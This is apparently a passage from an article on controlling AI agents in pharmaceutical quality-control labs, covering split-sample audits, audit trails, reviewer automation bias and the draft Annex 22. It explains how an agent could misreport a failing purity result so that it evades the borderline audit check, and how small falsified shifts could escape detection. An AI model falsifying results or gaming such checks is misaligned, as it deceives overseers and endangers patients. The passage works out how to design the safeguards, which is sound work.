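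The quality unit keeps part of every batch's sample. After the agent's result is final, the unit sends a second laboratory every sample with a result within one percentage point of a limit, and a random 5 percent of the others. Split samples first revealed the false results at ALS Houston. Choosing the samples afterwards prevents the agent from taking special care with them, as staff at Lakewood may have done with test samples they recognised. An agent with access to this rule could avoid the borderline check by reporting 99.5 percent instead of 98.1, and then only the random checks might catch it. The second laboratory should not use the same model, which could repeat the error. Even with a different model, a shift of 0.9 points could pass for an ordinary difference between laboratories, and the average difference between the laboratories over many batches would reveal it only if the agent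 had altered most of them.

The agent can't change or switch off the audit trail the way analysts at Adamson could. An ordinary program recalculates every result from the raw signal, and a reviewer examines any differences from the agent's results. To avoid the conflict of interest at Able, the reviewer must not report to the person responsible for the test. Even a careful reviewer would miss a vial filled from a better batch. A camera over the preparation bench might catch that, if someone watched the recording.

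### What the safeguards cost

An agent can work all night, when the people who approve its decisions have usually gone home. If each injection takes ten minutes, the run above takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. If a fault at 2 a.m. has to wait for a reviewer at 8 a.m., the laboratory loses enough time for more than two runs. The agent that Liu and colleagues tested could not have worked alone for hours if a person had to approve each repeat.

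Under the draft Annex 22, a company that tests a model less thoroughly may have to review every output. ISPE objected to the time this would take and proposed automatic monitoring that would call in an expert only when something looked abnormal.

Each of an AI agent's results can look normal even when the overall pattern is wrong. Writing in Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Staff approved the ratings one by one, and each seemed reasonable. When they compared several months of ratings, they found that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high-risk, although some should have been. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site only did packaging. A laboratory should therefore also look for patterns, such as whether an agent's requests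 for repeat injections mostly follow failing results.

Reviewers may also begin to approve by habit. Drapeau warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and wants companies to test whether reviewers can find specific errors under realistic time pressure. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 chromatograms a day and one in 500 has a bad baseline. The reviewer will see a real error about once every ten working days, which makes it easy to stop looking. The laboratory could add one deliberately faulty chromatogram a day, kept separate from the batch records. A reviewer who catches 45 of 60 planted errors probably misses about a quarter of similar real ones.

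Such tests would also help with another requirement of the draft Annex 22, that a model perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau says that most organisations have never measured their human error rate. A laboratory could measure its analysts' error rate by giving them the same faulty chromatograms before introducing an agent.

Fixed rules also block legitimate judgement, such as correcting a baseline that the software has misplaced. If 3 percent of chromatograms need a correction and the errors are independent, 39 percent of 16-injection runs will contain at least one and have to wait for a chemist. If only 0.1 percent need a correction, fewer than 2 percent of runs will have to wait. The design is therefore practical for a purity test with one tall, isolated peak, but much less practical for trace impurities or biological products.

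Those harder tests are also where an agent's judgement would be most useful. In the purity test, people and fixed rules make nearly all the important decisions, and an ordinary script could run the sequence. EMA asked its experts whether safeguards could become so burdensome that a company should not use generative AI for certain critical tasks. For a routine purity test, the answer may well be yes. A laboratory might benefit more, with less risk, by using the agent to schedule work, diagnose instrument faults and draft investigation reports for a chemist to check.
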